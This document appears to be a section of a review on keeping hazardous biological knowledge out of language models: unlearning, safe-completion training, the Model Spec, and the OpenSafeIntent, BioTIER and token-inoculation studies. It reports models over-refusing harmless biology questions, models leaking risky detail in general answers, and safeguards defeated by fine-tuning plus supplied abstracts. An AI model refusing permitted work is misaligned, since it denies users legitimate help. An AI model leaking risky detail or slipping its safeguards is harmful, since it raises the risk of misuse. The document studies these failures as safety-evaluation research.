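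Models have difficulty rebuilding missing detail if they can't write down the intermediate step. Imran and colleagues review several studies that found the same weakness. In November 2026, *Physics of Language Models* reported a test in which models had to identify an unnamed person and then give a birth year, without mentioning the person. Most did no better than guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest models, with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, and mostly vanished when 500 tokens of background text were added. According to the paper, larger models with more training may well do better.

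This limit gives a developer little protection, because a model that writes out its reasoning only has to make one step at a time. It can write that Carl's father is Ben, then that Ben's mother is Ann, and then conclude that Ann is Carl's grandmother. The more important limit is that reasoning needs premises. If the model has lost "Ben is Carl's father" and everything that implies it, it can't work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother, however long it reasons.

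### Documents in the prompt

A user who has the missing document can give it to the model. Filtering training data and unlearning change what is in the weights, but they don't control what a user types or what a search tool retrieves. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect unlearning would therefore be insufficient, and that developers would still need to filter content while the model is in use.

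O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology from a passage in the prompt, unless the team added circuit breaking. To test this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could already answer and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Every combination of safeguards failed when the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

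The test shows that filtered models can find an answer in a short text, which is much easier than guiding someone through a long protocol. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models can pick up new information from a prompt but be unable to use it flexibly, though written reasoning partly helped.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can search for a document can read it without a model, so the uplift is probably limited. This argument is convincing if the model only repeats the document, but less so if the model also guides the user through it. A good general understanding of medicine would make a model a better guide to a transplant manual, so preserving topic knowledge may make this route more effective.

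The same ability is useful to a company that controls access to its model. The company could train one model without the hazardous detail, keep the detail in a separate database and let the model retrieve it only for trusted users.

### Whether harmless pieces add up to a procedure

The broadest argument against selective removal is that harmless pieces of knowledge can combine into a dangerous ability. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as a fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge from different fields. A developer can list facts to remove, but they warn that harmful capabilities may emerge "even from combinations of seemingly harmless knowledge". Barez, Fu and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a person's data are specific and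 identifiable.

They add that a model that no longer knows one way to achieve a result may use what it still knows to work out a different one, which nobody thought to remove or test for. They also see a drawback to removing too much, since a model that doesn't understand a security flaw may fail to recognise or avoid it.

People have rebuilt missing detail before. The three young physicists at Livermore designed a nuclear weapon on paper from unclassified sources, and the judge in the *Progressive* case thought that assembling public facts could save a country time. But the review of open problems by Barez and colleagues supports this part of its case mainly with hypothetical examples. The experiments with linked facts show that a model's remaining knowledge can imply a single missing fact, but not that it can imply a whole procedure.

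The main reply is that general principles don't determine many of the details in practical procedures. Unlike the rules of kinship, which settle who Carl's grandmother is, the principles of biology don't fully determine how to preserve a kidney. They show that cold protects it, but surgeons had to find a good preserving fluid by experiment, and a hospital's protocol also reflects its equipment and habits. Some of the skill is tacit, so it was never in the text.

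Small gaps add up over a long procedure. Suppose a protocol contains 20 details that the principles leave open, and a well-informed model guesses each correctly 80% of the time. If the guesses are independent, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

This calculation is too reassuring in some cases, because many procedures tolerate errors and a person who sees a step fail can ask the model what to change. Missing details are also easier to find when failures show quickly. A surgeon may wait days to learn whether a transplanted kidney will work, but a programmer can run code and see at once whether it works, so a model could find many missing details in computing by trial and error.

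The reply also assumes the model has kept only principles. In practice, it will probably also keep detailed instructions for related tasks, such as joining blood vessels in other operations. Adapting those instructions would leave far fewer details to guess than working from biological principles.

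## Withholding detail in the answer while the knowledge stays

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to leave operational knowledge out of its answers, rather than removing that knowledge from the weights. Such a model might contain a whole transplant protocol and explain to a patient why the new kidney needs a blood supply, but decline to name the vessel surgeons join first. The older approach trained models to refuse risky requests altogether, so the patient might not have got the explanation either.

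### Safe-completion

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes safe-completion, the approach OpenAI used for GPT-5. It trains a model to answer as helpfully as a safety policy allows, often in general terms, instead of refusing.

A model trained to refuse has to guess from the wording of a request whether the user means harm, and then answers either fully or not at all. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave a complete technical answer to a neutrally worded request but refused the same request when it sounded more suspicious, even though the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

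Safe-completion teaches a model to choose between three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a general answer without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't ban it;
- a polite refusal with a short reason and some alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

The model first learns from examples written by a model that consulted the safety policy before answering. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it tries out answers and receives a reward for each. One grader scores the answer's helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety, s, on the same scale. The reward is:

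r = h × s

Suppose a policy restricted surgical detail and a user asked how surgeons connect a donated kidney. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full protocol | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A general explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A general explanation that also gives the order of the vessels | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

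Multiplying the scores gives both the full protocol and the flat refusal a low combined score. But an answer that leaks a little detail can still score highest if the leak makes it useful enough, as in the last row. So how much detail the model learns to reveal depends on how heavily the safety grader penalizes small leaks.

OpenAI also changed the policy that the safety grader applies to requests about wrongdoing. The old policy focused on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. Under the new one, an answer is unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Procedural guidance and troubleshooting can both count, and they correspond to the steps and judgement levels of the four-level scale of knowledge. Suggesting ideas can count too, so the policy also covers some help without operational detail.

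This threshold resembles uplift, but the grader has only the request and the answer, so it has to guess what the user could already do. Intent still matters when a user says he wants to hurt someone. The model should then refuse even general information it would give to anyone else.

### What OpenAI's tests found

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT users. A reasoning model graded the answers. For dual-use requests, the share of safe answers was nine percentage points higher for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3.

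They also used 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. Of the answers the grader considered unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages measure how serious the unsafe answers were, not how often the models gave them. GPT-5 also gave safe answers more often than o3.

However, GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training. To isolate the effect of safe-completion, the team trained two versions of a smaller model that were identical except that one used safe-completion and the other used refusal training. On the biology prompts, safe-completion matched refusal training in how often the answers were safe. Its clearest benefit was that its safe answers were more helpful, by about half a point on a four-point scale. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

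Reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions about answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal answer in 30%. But OpenAI chose these reviewers for their record on general office work, and someone without specialist training could easily miss a single phrase in a biology answer that would help a specialist.

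### The Model Spec

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, the company ruled out detailed instructions for building a bomb but held that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. This is close to the distinction between operational and topic knowledge.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It organises its guidance around five values, one of which is minimising harm (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

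The revision does not seem to have moved those boundaries much. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the red-line principles were unchanged and the document as a whole was similar in practice. He also notes that the new text encourages the model to ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed.

The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that the company acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

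### Whether a general answer is a safe one

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenSafeIntent* that general answers about risky subjects are often unsafe, although safe-completion relies on the assumption that they are usually safe.

They built 115 sets of prompts, each about a single task. Every set has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one, for a total of 805 prompts. In a set about transplants, for example, the task might be to explain how a hospital's checks on living donors can fail. The benign version could come from a nurse who carries out the checks, the ambiguous version from someone who gives no reason, and the malicious version from someone who says he wants to sell a kidney illegally.

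The team gave the prompts to 20 models and sorted the answers to the ambiguous requests by type. The examples in the table are invented, and the figures are averages over the models.

| Type of answer | What it might contain in the transplant case | Share of answers | Share of these that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the risky topic | An overview of where the checks are weakest | 22.0% | 58.1% |
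| Concrete answer to a safer task | A checklist for staff who suspect that someone is paying a donor | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer | An account of how each check can fail | 21.6% | 52.1% |

The remaining 2% or so were refusals. High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, although they left out the procedure. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a general answer can still serve the request's risky purpose by revealing a mechanism, a weak point or a strategy. For example, an organ broker who learns which check is weakest knows where to concentrate, even without instructions. The checklist for staff is more detailed than the overview, but its details serve a different task.

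The team also counted a model as consistent on a set only if its answers to the benign, ambiguous and malicious versions were all safe. Models were most consistent on requests for a plan or procedure, and markedly less so on requests for an explanation or troubleshooting. Requests for steps may be easier to recognise as risky. The lower consistency on explanations is awkward for a developer who wants to preserve topic knowledge, because explaining how things work is a large part of it.

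Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. On average, models gave safe answers to all five wordings of an ambiguous request for only 53% of requests. They gave all unsafe answers for 21% and a mix of safe and unsafe answers for 25%.

Some models gave unsafe answers to requests they could apparently identify as calling for caution. When the team showed GPT-5.4 the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked how a model should respond, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

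### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, helped select the prompts and was one of the 20 models tested. To check its grading, four computer science students rated 120 answers from a single model. On ambiguous requests, the grader rated harm 0.71 points lower than the students did, on a scale from 0 to 3. If this holds for other models, people would have found more of the answers unsafe. The check doesn't show whether the grader was equally lenient towards each type of answer, and uneven leniency could change how the types compare.

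Another problem is that a low unsafe rate is partly built into the definition of the second type. An answer belongs to that type if it turns the request into a safer task, so sorting it there already involves some judgement that it is safer.

The prompts are few, and GPT-5.4 wrote them. The 115 sets cover six kinds of request and seven kinds of harm, from weapons to harassment, fraud and invasion of privacy, so each kind of request has only about 19 sets on average. Testing 20 models produces many answers but doesn't add tasks. The average rate may also overstate the danger of general answers in biology, where much of the difficulty lies in the details, because it includes areas such as fraud and harassment, where a general idea may be most of what someone needs.

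The biggest weakness is that the models chose how to answer each prompt. They may have given high-level answers mostly to the riskiest prompts, on which any answer is more likely to be unsafe. Suppose that answers of every type are unsafe 70% of the time on hard prompts and 15% of the time on easy ones. If 80% of the high-level answers and 10% of the reframed ones were responses to hard prompts, the unsafe rates would be:

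high-level answers: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 15% = 59%

reframed answers: 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 15% = 20.5%

These invented figures nearly reproduce the published gap, even though the type of answer has no effect in them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a model answer every prompt in each of the three ways and comparing the results prompt by prompt.

The study therefore doesn't show that reframing a request makes an answer safer, or that a general answer is as risky as a direct one to the same question. The share of high-level answers rated unsafe is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a comparison. If even a lenient grader rated more than half of them unsafe, a developer can't assume that an answer is harmless just because it contains no steps.

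### Refusing the right questions in biology

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures whether models withhold dangerous biology without withholding the rest. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Models should not answer 398 of them for the general public, though verified researchers could get answers to the less dangerous ones. Models should always answer the other 144. Many of these ask for harmless, general or widely known information about risky subjects, so they come close to testing whether a model will share what it knows about a hazardous topic.

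The team tested 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on risky prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

Most of the harmless questions that the strictest models refused bordered on dangerous subjects, and Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Users therefore mainly lost access to topic knowledge of the hazardous field, while ordinary biology was largely unaffected. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a newer model, Fable 5, in August 2026, so these figures may not describe its current models.

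Stricter protection need not have this cost. In July, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models that they had first run in May:

| Model | Risky prompts refused in May | Risky prompts refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Gemini became much stricter on risky prompts, but its score on harmless ones barely changed. Almost all of its new refusals came from Google's surrounding system, not from the model's own replies. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by SecureBio, the non-profit behind the benchmark, interprets such shifts as a sign that developers keep adjusting their safeguards. A limit on answers is easier to change than the contents of the model's weights, so a test result can go out of date within weeks.

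BioTIER can't show how well safe-completion works, because it counts a generic answer in place of the requested information as a refusal, so a useful general explanation gets the same score as a curt "no". It also treats the general explanation as safe, whereas Uppaal and colleagues' grader rated more than half of such answers unsafe. An answer with the requested content counts as a failure even if it is wrong or useless in practice.

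Other benchmarks suggest that models refuse the wrong things. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts, in groups that differ only in their level of risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and three models failed to refuse even the prompts that every model should refuse. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) looked at AI agents used in research. LatchBio's post about the work, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, reports that systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific requests more often than requests with a hidden danger.

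A strict model also gives limited protection when other models are permissive. DeepSeek-V3.1 by itself answered 95% of BioTIER's risky prompts, and adding more models raised the share answered to only 97.5%.

### Keeping the knowledge behind a gate

Refusal training and unlearning both tend to affect answers to harmless questions similar to the hazardous ones they target. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that this happens partly because developers try to make the hazardous knowledge less accessible to the model, and that a model can refuse more precisely if it knows the answer it has to withhold.

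Token inoculation adds a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text. The model then learns to give the hazardous answer to a question when the marker is present and to refuse the same question when it is absent. The company that runs the model controls the marker and leaves it out when serving the public, so users get the refusal. The knowledge stays in the weights, but users can't get it by typing the marker into a question. In the developers' test, doing so slightly increased the number of refusals.

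The table shows multiple-choice results for Qwen2.5-14B, the main model in the study. General knowledge is an average over MMLU's biology, virology and non-science questions.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Refusals count as wrong answers, so some WMDP scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. Token inoculation was much less damaging than refusal training alone, but only slightly better than RMU on these two measures.

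The difference from RMU was clearer when the models had to write their own answers. With token inoculation, the model refused 88% of the hazardous questions, while the RMU model hardly ever refused and answered 91% of them incorrectly. An incorrect answer can still contain dangerous detail. At least one of three AI judges found actionable information in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers, compared with 6.9% for token inoculation.

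Even so, the model with token inoculation refused many harmless questions. It refused 30% of MMLU's virology questions, while the original model refused none. A model given only refusal training refused 48%.

Lee and colleagues tested whether knowledge makes refusal more precise by varying how many of the answers the model learned behind the marker were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a correlation of 0.54 over 24 training runs. This supports their argument, though training on wrong answers might also have harmed the model in other ways. If they are right, a developer who removes operational knowledge may make the model worse at recognising which questions to refuse.

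The marker did not separate operational detail from general understanding very well. A program placed it according to how closely a sentence's wording resembled lists of keywords. At the setting that worked best for multiple-choice questions, the program marked about 40% of the sentences in WMDP's biology documents. One marked sentence in the paper lists the immune cells that control a common virus, which is textbook knowledge.

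The method also depends on the company keeping the weights private. Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who have the weights, and acknowledge that an open-weight model would also need defences that act on the weights.
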